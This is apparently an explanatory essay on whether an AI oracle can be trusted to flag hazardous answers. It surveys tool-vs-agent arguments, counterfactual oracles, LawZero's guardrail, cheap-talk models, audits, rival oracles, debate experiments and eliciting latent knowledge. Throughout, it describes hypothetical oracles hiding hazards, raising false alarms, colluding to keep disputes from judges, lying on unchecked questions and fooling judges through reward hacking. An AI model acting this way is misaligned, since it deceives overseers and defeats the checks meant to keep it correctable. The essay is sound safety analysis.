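An oracle that wanted nothing, or nothing that depended on how people react to its answers, would have no motive to misreport hazards. Its flags could still be wrong, but only by mistake. People have argued over whether such an oracle is possible since at least 2008, and some have since developed the idea into designs with explicit rewards and mathematical bounds.

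### Does answering questions require goals?

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. There are far more wrong answers than right ones, so something has to steer the system as it chooses what to look up and which lines of reasoning to follow. Telling someone the time relies on a watch you bought for that purpose and on skills you learned as a baby, even though it doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

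An oracle with the goal of answering well would find other things useful, such as more computing power. In an extreme example on LessWrong, an oracle works out that it could answer more accurately if it turned all the matter outside its box into computer hardware. An oracle that stayed in its box could seek more computing power on a smaller scale through its flags, like the one that cleared only the power station beside its own computers.

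Yudkowsky also asked whether an oracle would care enough about the consequences of its answers to warn people when something they value was at stake. If it cares about nothing, it seems to have no reason to warn anyone. If it cares about everything people care about, its makers have already solved the problem of giving an AI human values, which they built an oracle to avoid. An oracle can predict harm without caring about it, which weakens this dilemma, but people would still have to tell it which outcomes to watch for.

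Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, argued that an AI could be built with no motive to mislead its users. He was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, and was explaining why it would not recommend Yudkowsky's institute. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. It isn't designed to maximise anything through the driver's choice, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

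Karnofsky called such a system a tool. It calculates from a fixed set of data which action would most increase some quantity, then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely intermediate results. An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky wrote that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but that there is no reason to expect it to deceive anyone deliberately. If he is right, a tool's hazard flag would be just another part of the summary, like a notice that a route has tolls.

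Yudkowsky replied that the hard part is the summary. If you ask a chess computer why it recommends moving a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions. Any readable summary leaves out nearly all of it, so the tool needs a rule for choosing what to show. If the rule is to pick the summary that gives the user the most accurate beliefs, the tool must predict how the user will react to different wordings and choose between them on that basis, as a manipulator does. If the rule is instead to pick the summary that leads to the best results, the tool may have a reason to mislead people for their own good.

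Karnofsky's argument works best for software whose steps a programmer has written, because the programmer can then leave out the step that carries out the action. Today's AI systems instead learn most of what they do from data. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind them, calls the process "more like growing a plant or animal" in TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. A system that only answers questions may still have picked up goals in training that nobody programmed, so its makers have to examine what they reward as well as what they let it do.

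### Rewards that ignore the reader

*Thinking inside the box* describes calculated indifference, a method that gives an AI no stake in whether a chosen event happens. The AI's designers adjust its rewards so that it expects the same total either way. For an oracle, the event could be someone reading its answer.

Suppose an oracle can give an honest answer, which is worth 10 points to it if people read it and 5 if nobody does, or a manipulative one, which is worth 100 if people read it and 2 if nobody does. If people read 99% of its answers, the manipulative one is worth 99.02 points on average and the honest one 9.95. The oracle's makers then add a correction whenever somebody reads an answer, equal to the answer's unread value minus its read value. The correction is −98 for the manipulative answer and −5 for the honest one. Each answer is now worth its unread value whether or not anyone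 reads it, so the oracle gets 5 points for the honest answer and 2 for the manipulative one.

The makers need to know what the oracle expects from each answer, and they have to define exactly which event it should be indifferent to. An oracle indifferent to whether the chief engineer reads its answer may still care whether her assistant does.

Armstrong and O'Rourke get a similar result with a simpler reward. In their counterfactual oracle, chance decides whether anyone will see an answer. Usually people do see it, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally there is an "erasure", when the answer goes to an automatic checker instead, which waits to see what happens and scores the answer. The reward is

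*R* = *I*ₑ × *S*(*F*, *o*)

where *I*ₑ is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 if not, *F* is the true value of whatever people asked about, and *o* is the oracle's answer. *S* is a scoring rule that pays best, on average, for an honest estimate, such as −(*F* − *o*)². The oracle earns points only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best to state the value it expects in that case. It gains nothing from manipulating readers because it is never paid when there are any.

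To see what this does to accuracy, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When people did see it, a company's profit was 70% of its unseen profit plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned to predict the unseen cases almost perfectly. Its forecast of 25 for the first company is honest, but it is accurate only if nobody sees it, because publishing it would change the profit to 0.7 × 25 + 0.6 × 25, or 32.5.

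Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, does have readers, but it can choose only from a list of answers that people believe to be safe. To find out which of several companies' shares will do best next week, they suggest the reward

*R*(*o*) = (|*L*| − *r*(*o*)) / (|*L*| − 1)

where |*L*| is the number of companies on the list and *r*(*o*) is the place in which the chosen company finishes. With five companies, the oracle gets 1 point for picking the best performer, 0.75 for the runner-up and nothing for the worst.

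The oracle must care only about its reward for the current question. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over several answers that are harmless on their own. Splitting a question among several oracles carries the same risk. Suppose people are confident that any five-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes ten bits. If they ask two oracles for five bits each, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message. People have to check and reward the first answer before they ask for the second.

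Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle maximises the reward they define. That is a fair way to test a reward, but a system that picked up other goals in training might put little weight on its score.

### Scoring a forecast of harm

These designs should make an oracle's answers less manipulative, so fewer of them should need flagging. They do much less to make the flags honest. Armstrong and O'Rourke don't apply their designs to hazard flags, but one of their examples shows the difficulty. If people ask a counterfactual oracle whether a medical treatment will work, they have to test the treatment whenever an answer is erased, or the checker has no result to score the answer against.

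By the same reasoning, an oracle that forecasts the harm from releasing an answer can be scored only if people release the answer whenever they erase the forecast. Suppose the answer is a recipe for a cheap explosive. In an erasure, people publish the recipe without seeing the warning, and the checker counts the casualties. Producing the training signal therefore causes the harm that the flag was meant to prevent.

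Making erasures rare reduces the harm they cause but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose an oracle answers 10,000 questions a year, 1% of the answers are hazardous, and people erase one forecast in a thousand. On average, they will release one hazardous answer without warning every ten years. That might be tolerable if the worst hazard is a rise in insurance premiums, but not if one of the answers explains how to create a plague.

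An oracle that understood its reward might not need to experience any erasures, as long as it believed people would carry them out. A superintelligent oracle could probably tell when they wouldn't. If people always kept recipes for plagues locked up during an erasure, no plague would follow, and the oracle would get its best score by forecasting no plague. Its flags would then be least reliable for the worst hazards.

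The low-bandwidth design looks better suited to flags, since a yes/no flag is about as short as a message can be. But the flag can affect its own score if people release whatever the oracle calls safe, withhold whatever it calls hazardous, and mark the flag correct if it matches what happens.

| | The oracle reports "safe" | The oracle reports "hazardous" |
|---|---|---|
| The answer would do harm | People release it and harm follows, so the report scores as wrong | People withhold it and no harm follows, so the report scores as wrong |
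| The answer is harmless | People release it and no harm follows, so the report scores as right | People withhold it and no harm follows, so the report scores as wrong |

The oracle never gets credit for a correct warning, so it scores at least as well by calling every answer safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking a low-bandwidth oracle only questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. Asking whether an answer is hazardous doesn't qualify, because people act on the flag. For choosing research projects, they suggest funding the oracle's pick along with a random one and comparing the two. The equivalent for flags would be to release some flagged answers at random, which has the same drawback as the counterfactual design.

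People could reduce that drawback by scoring the forecast against the vote of a twelve-person panel instead of the harm itself. In an erasure, only the panel would read the answer, in a sealed room. But the oracle would then have no reason to mention a danger that all twelve would miss.

### Training a predictor that has no stake

Another approach is to train an oracle on facts that are already known and never reward it for the effects of its answers. Bengio and others proposed this in 2025 under the name Scientist AI, and that June Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to build it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument that such an oracle would be safe.

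The core of the system, called the Predictor, estimates how likely a statement is to be true given the evidence. Its target is the Bayesian posterior. To get a posterior, you start with a prior, which is a probability for each possibility before seeing any data, and then revise it in light of the data. The Predictor makes these estimates for a vast number of true-or-false statements in ordinary language.

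Most of the training data is text that people wrote, and a system that learns to imitate people may pick up their goals and their habits of deception. LawZero's remedy is to label the text before training. "The mayor wrote that the bridge is safe" is recorded as a fact, while "the bridge is safe" is a separate statement whose truth is unknown. The Predictor then has to explain why the mayor wrote it, which may be because the bridge is safe or because an election is near. When people later ask about the bridge, their question is about the second statement, so they should get the Predictor's own estimate of whether the bridge is safe instead of an imitation of the mayor.

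Training must also be "consequence-invariant", meaning the developers never select or reward a version of the Predictor for what happened after people used its answers. They can't choose between two saved versions by checking which one forecast better once in use. The wheat-forecasting oracle that kept quiet about a hazard to calm the market would get no reward for a calm market.

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. People can ask it what would happen if they published a particular answer, and it treats publication as an outside intervention in the world it is describing. Hazard flags need this kind of forecast, and nobody has to release anything dangerous to train the Predictor. But this also means nobody checks the forecast against a real release, so people must trust the Predictor to generalise from the evidence it already has.

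### How the system withholds an answer

LawZero's design includes a hazard flag, which Bengio and colleagues call a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the Predictor estimates the probability of a specified harm if people get the answer and if they don't. The system withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the probability that the harm happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

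Suppose a city has a 1% chance of a serious blackout this year, and publishing an answer about its power grid would raise that to 9%. The odds rise almost tenfold, or about 2.3 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of 2 would withhold the answer. It would also withhold an answer that raised the chance from one in a million to one in 100,000, because that is a tenfold rise too. People who choose the threshold therefore need to choose the list of harms carefully, or the system will withhold many answers over very small risks.

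A single probability can also hide disagreement between explanations of the evidence. Suppose the oracle has three theories about a new fertiliser. It gives 90% to a theory on which the chance of a fatal explosion is 0.1%, 9% to one on which the chance is 30%, and 1% to one on which it is 90%. The weighted average is about 3.7%, which might be low enough to pass a safety check. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio et al., 2024) proposes a more cautious bound, which is the probability of harm under the most alarming theory that is still plausible. If "plausible" means at least 5% likely, the bound for the fertiliser is 30%.

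That bound holds only if the oracle considers the true theory and has not dropped it as implausible. If the 1% theory is true, the real risk is 90% and the bound is wrong. Lowering the cutoff to 0.5% would fix this case, but the oracle would then take many more far-fetched theories seriously and raise many more false alarms.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

The newer paper's main result concerns a different probability, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor at all. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, would raise the odds of a specified serious harm beyond a set limit. The bound is

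chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

To bound the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor, they sort all possible Predictors into bands of similar loss, a measure of how far a Predictor is from the ideal estimates. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. If one in a billion Predictors is dangerous in the worst band and training multiplies the share by no more than a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

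Rarity alone doesn't show that training will avoid dangerous forecasters. Hardly any untrained neural network can forecast the price of wheat, yet training reliably finds one that can. Sorting by loss is meant to address this problem. Training selects for low loss, so it will find good forecasters however rare they are, but the loss does not favor a dangerous forecaster over an equally accurate safe one. The bound depends on this being true, and *C* measures how far it fails. The algebra is simple, but it is hard to establish that *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that they are, without measuring either.

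The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm takes many coordinated failures. Suppose a plot needs the guardrail to miss twenty dangerous answers, and one Predictor in ten would miss any given one. If the misses are independent, only one Predictor in 10²⁰ would let the whole plot through. If the harm needs only one missed answer, the share is one in ten, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

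Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones. That limit matters a great deal for hazard flags, because one answer can be enough to do the damage. Calling a lethal virus harmless might count as a very large error. Slightly underestimating how many people would misuse a lock-picking method would not, but the answer would still help burglars.

### Objections and replies

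Yudkowsky's worry applies here too, since a good predictor might try to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that training doesn't reward this. Any changes the Predictor's answers make to the world can enter the data for a later training run, but they can't affect the current run, which uses a fixed set of data. This is a good reply to the claim that training would teach such a goal. The Predictor could still acquire one by accident, and for that case Bengio and colleagues rely on the bound.

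A system might also say one thing and believe another. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people can't check the report. Part of LawZero's answer is to make the system write its reasoning as plain statements, each with a probability that affects the final estimate. A false explanation would then have to be numerically consistent as well as plausible. Bengio and colleagues concede that this doesn't fully solve ELK, because a network could hold beliefs it never states.

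The safety argument mainly addresses missed warnings and offers less protection against false alarms. The guardrail compares each answer with saying nothing, so silence always passes. An oracle with a motive to keep a vaccine from people could overstate the vaccine's dangers, and the system would withhold it. The defense against this is the claim that training gives the Predictor no such motive.

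Bengio and colleagues specify what the labelling of text must achieve, but they don't supply a finished method. They also assume that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and they leave out deliberate misuse by people and honest mistakes. For example, if the data don't contain enough information to show that a chemical is dangerous, an honest Predictor will still approve a recipe for it.

In January 2026 Bengio was "very convinced" that AI without hidden goals is possible, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026), which relays an interview with Fortune. The formal argument followed in July. LawZero's accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says the argument rests on assumptions. It proposes experiments to test them but gives no results.

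LawZero started with about $30 million and a little over a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio hopes to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at full scale. He thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the AI it monitors. An oracle that checks its own answers meets that condition, but the answer and the check share blind spots. If the Predictor wrongly believes that a compound is harmless, it will explain how to make it without flagging the answer.

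## Can rewards, audits or rival oracles make honest flagging pay?

If an oracle might have a motive to misreport hazards, people can try to make honesty its best option. Economists have long studied a similar problem with human advisers, such as a mechanic who earns more if you buy a new gearbox. Their work shows how much you can learn from a biased adviser even without rewards, checks or rivals.

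### What a slightly biased oracle can tell people

Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it carries no penalty in itself and nobody can check it, as is true of most hazard flags.

Suppose the danger of each answer is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and only the oracle knows it. People restrict each answer in proportion to the danger they expect, from 0 (publish it) to 1 (lock it away). The oracle wants every answer restricted by 0.1 less than people would choose if they knew the danger, and it dislikes restrictions above its preferred level as strongly as those equally far below.

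The oracle can't simply report the number. If people believed it, an oracle that saw a danger of 0.5 would report 0.4. People would learn to add 0.1, the oracle would respond by taking off 0.2, and soon the figures would mean nothing.

A yes/no flag can still work. Suppose the oracle flags every answer above some split, *s*. Unflagged answers then have an average danger of *s*/2 and flagged ones (1 + *s*)/2, so people restrict them by those amounts. For an answer exactly at the split, the oracle must have no preference between flagging and silence, or it would move the split. The restriction it wants there, *s* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between the two on offer:

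*s* − 0.1 = *s*/2 + 0.25, which gives *s* = 0.7

People restrict unflagged answers by 0.35 and flagged ones by 0.85. If an answer's danger is 0.65, the oracle wants a restriction of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it stays silent. If the danger is 0.75, it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it flags the answer. People can believe the flag because the oracle has no reason to flag falsely.

The oracle can't credibly send a third message, such as "moderately dangerous". By the same calculation, each band of danger must be 0.4 shorter than the one below it. That is four times the gap between what the oracle and people want. Even if the top band shrank to nothing, the other two would need lengths of 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to 1.2, more than the whole scale.

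With a gap of *g*, the split is at 0.5 + 2*g*. It reaches 1 when the gap is 0.25, which leaves no answers to flag. At that gap or any larger one, people can learn nothing from the oracle's messages and do best to restrict every answer by 0.5.

These results depend on people knowing the gap between the oracle's goals and their own. An oracle that wanted 0.1 *more* restriction would flag everything above 0.3 instead of 0.7. If people don't know which of these two oracles they have, they don't know what its flags mean. With a superintelligent oracle, they might not know the gap even roughly.

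### Hazards that the oracle can prove

If the oracle's flags are cheap talk, it can claim anything. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009) contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which an adviser can withhold information but can't lie. Grossman and Milgrom began that theory in 1981.

Suppose the oracle wants as little restriction as possible and can either prove how dangerous an answer is or stay silent. Danger is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and people restrict each answer by the danger they expect. If the oracle always stayed silent, people would restrict every answer by 0.5, so it would do better to prove the danger of every answer below 0.5. The answers it stayed silent on would then have an average danger of 0.75, so it would do better to prove the danger of those below 0.75 too. This continues until the oracle has proved the danger of all but the very worst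 answers, and people treat silence as a sign of extreme danger. Even an oracle too biased to convey anything by cheap talk would therefore reveal almost everything.

This works only if the oracle can prove how dangerous its answers are. Suppose it has proof for only half of them, and people can't tell which half. Silence may mean that an answer is terrible or that no proof exists. When the oracle has proof, it will reveal a danger below about 0.59 and keep quiet about anything higher. The answers it is silent about also have an average danger of about 0.59, so people restrict them all by that amount, including ones with a danger of 0.95.

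An oracle can rarely prove that an answer is hazardous. It could show reviewers a flaw in a lock by telling them how to open it, for example, but it couldn't prove that burglars would learn the method. Proving that an answer is safe is even harder, because the oracle would have to rule out every misuse by every reader. If people treated every answer without a proof of safety as dangerous, they would withhold most of what they built the oracle to find.

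### Paying for accurate warnings

People could also reward the oracle for being right, with a scoring rule like the one for counterfactual oracles. Such a rule is "proper" if a forecaster gets its best average score by reporting what it believes.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an oracle minimizes its expected penalty by reporting the probability it believes. Suppose it believes that releasing an answer has a 20% chance of causing harm. If it reports 20%, its expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. The penalty rises to about 0.18 if it reports 5% and to 0.20 if it reports 40%. In general, an oracle that believes *p* and reports *q* expects a penalty of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

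But the rule needs an outcome, and people never see the outcome of an answer they withhold. Counting the absence of harm against the flag, as in the low-bandwidth example, rewards the oracle for never flagging. The oracle can avoid every penalty by flagging everything if withheld answers are left out and it loses points for errors on the rest.

A reward scheme can avoid both problems by using only the outcomes people see, which are those of unflagged answers. Suppose the oracle earns 1 point for each unflagged answer that does no harm, loses 9 for each one that does, and gets nothing for flagged answers. If the chance of harm is *p*, leaving the answer unflagged earns (1 − *p*) − 9*p*, or 1 − 10*p*, on average. An oracle that cared only about points would therefore flag exactly those answers with more than a 10% chance of harm.

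Nobody ever finds out about a false alarm, so people have no evidence to justify a larger fine, and the oracle loses at most the one point it would have earned. The oracle that wanted the power station beside its own computers could flag the other nineteen designs and lose only 19 points. Raising all the payments would make it give up more, but people don't know how much the power station is worth to the oracle.

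The scheme also gives the oracle no reason to distinguish between degrees of danger once it has decided to flag, since it earns nothing whether the chance of harm is 11% or 99%. And the penalties for missed hazards may come too late. Gene tests might take years to disrupt an insurance market, and a bad enough catastrophe would leave nobody to deduct the points.

### Checking a random sample

*Thinking inside the box* suggests checking some of an oracle's answers at random. If an oracle misreports a fraction *e* of the time, its chance of passing a thousand random checks is (1 − *e*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *e* is 0.3%. People who find no errors in a thousand checks can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.3%. An oracle that answers 100,000 questions a year could still misreport on 300 of them.

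Occasional checks can also deter lying. Suppose a successful false alarm is worth 10 points to the oracle and people check one flag in a hundred. The penalty for a false alarm that is caught must then exceed 990 points, because 0.01 × 990 equals 0.99 × 10. But no penalty would deter an oracle that could gain control of the world with a single lie, because nobody could then impose it.

The 0.3% figure applies only to questions that people can check. Reviewers can tell whether a recipe for a known poison is dangerous, but not whether a compound nobody has made would be. A thousand correct flags on known poisons are therefore weak evidence about new compounds, which are the reason for asking the oracle.

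The figure also assumes that the oracle can't tell which questions people will check. If people can check one question in ten and the oracle knows which, it can flag honestly on those, lie about the rest and pass every check. A superintelligent oracle could probably make a good guess at which questions people can check, because textbooks and journals would show it what people already know.

People could make guessing harder by filing every flag and reviewing it decades later, once chemists knew enough to check it. The oracle would then have to predict which hazards chemists will understand in fifty years. But this would deter only an oracle that cares about the distant future, and the designs that reward an oracle only for the current question are meant to prevent it from caring that far ahead.

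### Asking several oracles

People who can't check an answer can compare it with another one. *Thinking inside the box* considers putting the same question to several oracles that can't communicate and rewarding them for agreeing. Each oracle has to guess what the others will answer, and the truth is the natural point of agreement, just as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main railway station.

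Rewarding two oracles for agreeing works best when there are many possible lies, because two liars would struggle to pick the same one. A yes/no flag allows only one lie. Suppose two honest oracles each judge 95% of answers correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of the time. If neither ever flags anything, they will agree every time, so they get more reward by never flagging than by flagging honestly.

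People could fix this by subtracting how often the two oracles agree on different questions, because oracles that never flag anything would agree just as often on those and earn nothing. The honest pair would earn 0.905 − 0.889, or about 0.016 points a question. But two oracles that flagged every question with an even number of letters would always agree on the same question and only half the time on different ones, so they would earn 0.5. Superintelligent oracles might well find a rule like this, and two copies of the same oracle could do it easily, since each could predict the other by working out what it would do itself.

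People also need a rule for when the oracles disagree. If people discard every disputed answer, a dishonest oracle can choose which answers they lose. An oracle that wants to keep a vaccine from people only has to flag the answer describing it, even if the honest oracle clears that answer. A lone oracle could also steer people by withholding answers, so adding a rival under this rule does not remove that power.

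Suppose people consult three oracles, one of which lies. The two honest oracles each miss 10% of hazards and wrongly flag 5% of harmless answers, independently of each other. The group's error rates depend on how many flags it takes to withhold an answer.

| People withhold an answer if | Chance that a hazard gets through when the liar hides it | Chance that people lose a harmless answer when the liar flags it |
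|---|---|---|
| any oracle flags it | 1% | 100% |
| at least two flag it | 19% | 9.75% |
| all three flag it | 100% | 0.25% |

Requiring two flags is a reasonable compromise if only one oracle lies, but two lying oracles can together decide every case. The figures for the honest oracles are optimistic, because systems trained on much the same text will probably miss some of the same hazards.

### Making the oracles argue

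People could have the oracles argue about a disputed answer instead of discarding it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and whatever one wins the other loses. The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

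"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that your passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need a list of every fact about both places, because each debater has a reason to raise the point that most damages the other's case.

Debate could also let a judge settle questions whose answers would take too long to check directly. Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are really 168. Bob asks her how many of them are below 500 and how many are above. At least one of her figures must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one and asks her to split that range again. After about ten splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove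 that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only short steps could settle every problem in a very large class, which includes working out the best moves in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

"AI safety via debate" also reports a simple test in which the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It recognised 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. An honest debater and a liar then each named a digit and took turns choosing pixels to reveal. The honest debater beat all nine possible lies on 88.9% of the images.

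Debate avoids the scoring problem because the judge's verdict sets the reward, so nobody has to release the answer. But this means the debaters are rewarded for persuading the judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a model in which two debaters each state a number and then take turns revealing facts. The debater whose number is closer to the judge's final belief gains points from the other, equal to the difference between their distances from that belief. If Alice puts the chance of harm at 0.4, Bob puts it at 0.9 and the judge ends up believing 0.5, then Alice gains 0.3 points and Bob loses 0.3, whatever the real chance is.

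They prove that the best strategy is to give the true answer if each debater can reveal as many facts as the question depends on, since either could then present all the relevant facts alone. The guarantee fails if debaters can reveal fewer. Their judge is also much better than a human one, because it can verify any single fact and draws exactly the right conclusion from the facts it sees.

### How debate has performed in 2025 and 2026

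In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged which of two statements about a little-known area of science or technology was true, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers arranged for about half of these judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

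Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% accuracy is not much better than guessing between the two statements. Groups of human judges did better with a weighted vote, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%. AI judges benefited less from the debates. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

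Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model answered programming and logic problems, a critic agreed or objected, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

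Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this one makes sense for hazard flags. A superintelligent critic would easily know more than its judge, but whether the judge could check the critic's claims would depend on the hazard. A reviewer can run code to check a claim that it fails, but can't start an epidemic to check a claim about how it would spread. Elasky and colleagues also found that the critic's opening objection provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. Stopping after a single exchange would expose reviewers to less persuasion.

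Training with debate has had some success too. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on maths problems and rewarded it for convincing a weaker AI judge that its solutions were right. With no critic, the model learned to fool the judge, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. When they also trained it to criticise its own solutions, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

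In early runs, though, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. An oracle arguing that an answer is too dangerous to release could win the same way, by listing so many possible disasters that the judge accepts its argument.

Whether a text is harmful is partly a matter of judgement, unlike the answer to a maths problem, which people can look up. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested debate on that question in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*. They collected 11,100 replies from AI models to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules) and had people rate how harmful each reply was. Then a critic argued that the reply was harmful, a defender argued that it wasn't, and a judge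 decided.

The experiment measured agreement with the human ratings by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Debate with a small model in all three roles scored 0.73. An earlier method that combined several judges scored 0.55 with the same small model, and GPT-4o, a larger model, scored 0.76 on its own. Debate therefore brought the small model close to GPT-4o's score at less than half the cost. However, human opinion was the standard, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate reveals harms that people would miss.

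### Could a debate settle a dispute over a flag?

Some of these disputes look suitable for debate. Irving and colleagues point out that if one debater gives a dangerous answer, the other can warn the judge while most of it stays hidden. Suppose Bob leaves a 200-page answer about door locks unflagged, and Alice claims that page 40 explains how to open any lock without a key. The judge can read one paragraph of page 40, or have a locksmith read it, without seeing the rest.

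Alice can't do this if the paragraph is too dangerous for the judge to read. Irving and colleagues compare such cases to an unrevealed coin toss, since two debaters can't usefully argue about whether the coin landed heads. The same problem arises when an oracle lists seven steps to an epidemic and refuses to describe step four. A rival may know that step four fails, but if it can't show the judge why, the judge has only the two oracles' conflicting claims to go on.

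Forecasts raise a different problem, because a dishonest debater can build an unlikely story from plausible steps. Suppose Alice describes ten events leading from an answer to a war, each with an even chance of following from the last. The chance that all ten happen is only 1 in 1,024. Bob can reply with an equally plausible story in which nothing happens, but he could answer an honest forecast the same way. Irving and colleagues suggest having the debaters state how confident they are in each step, but they don't solve the general problem of debating chance events.

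A liar can also break a false argument into so many small claims that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't find it, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents debate rules that guarantee honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does, as long as the problem is stable enough. Roughly, a problem is stable if small errors about the individual claims don't change the conclusion much. A long chain of events leading to a disaster may not be stable. If a disaster requires seven steps, its chance is 48% when each step has a 90% chance, but 21% when each has an 80% chance.

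A debate may therefore end with neither oracle able to prove its case. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified, which is better than forcing a verdict. But people would still have to decide whether to release the answer. If they always withheld it when a debate was unresolved, a dishonest oracle could block any answer it disliked by making the dispute impossible to resolve.

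Debate also needs oracles that want to beat each other. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then collude on consistent lies. Zero-sum rewards remove that incentive only if the oracles care more about winning than about what people do with the answer. If both want one company to control a country's grain, both can leave a plan for achieving this unflagged, and the judge will have no dispute to settle.

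## Can people learn what the oracle knows without relying on its report?

An oracle can only hide a hazard it knows about. If people could get at that knowledge directly, an oracle would gain much less by keeping quiet, and so would two oracles that colluded to keep a debate from exposing a hazard. Researchers have looked for ways to train an AI to report what it knows. They have also built lie detectors, which classify a model's statements by whether the model believes them.

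### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) with a story about a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's sensors and machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI runs it. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the current camera view and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owner judges the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good to her.

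Some plans look good only on video. In one, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The predicted video shows the diamond on its pedestal, so the owner approves the plan. But the predictor could only get the video right by working out that the photograph would be there, so it seems to know that the diamond would be gone. It doesn't tell the owner because it only predicts the video.

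The owner could add a reporter, a second part of the network that answers her questions using the predictor's internal workings. She can train it on simple cases, where she can see exactly what happened, but not on elaborate thefts, where she doesn't know the right answers. She would have to hope that its answers are also true in those complicated cases.

Two different kinds of reporter would do perfectly in this training. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's information about the diamond into words. A "human simulator" predicts what the owner would conclude from the video and reports that. In simple cases the owner's conclusion is correct, so both reporters give the same answers. If the diamond is gone but a photograph in front of the lens shows it on its pedestal, the direct translator reports that it is gone and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

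If the owner never makes a mistake, both reporters get the same training score, and it isn't obvious which one training will produce. If she does make mistakes, training favours the human simulator. Suppose she gets 100 of 10,000 training questions wrong. The direct translator is marked wrong on those 100, but the human simulator isn't, because it makes the same mistakes.

### The same problem in a hazard flag

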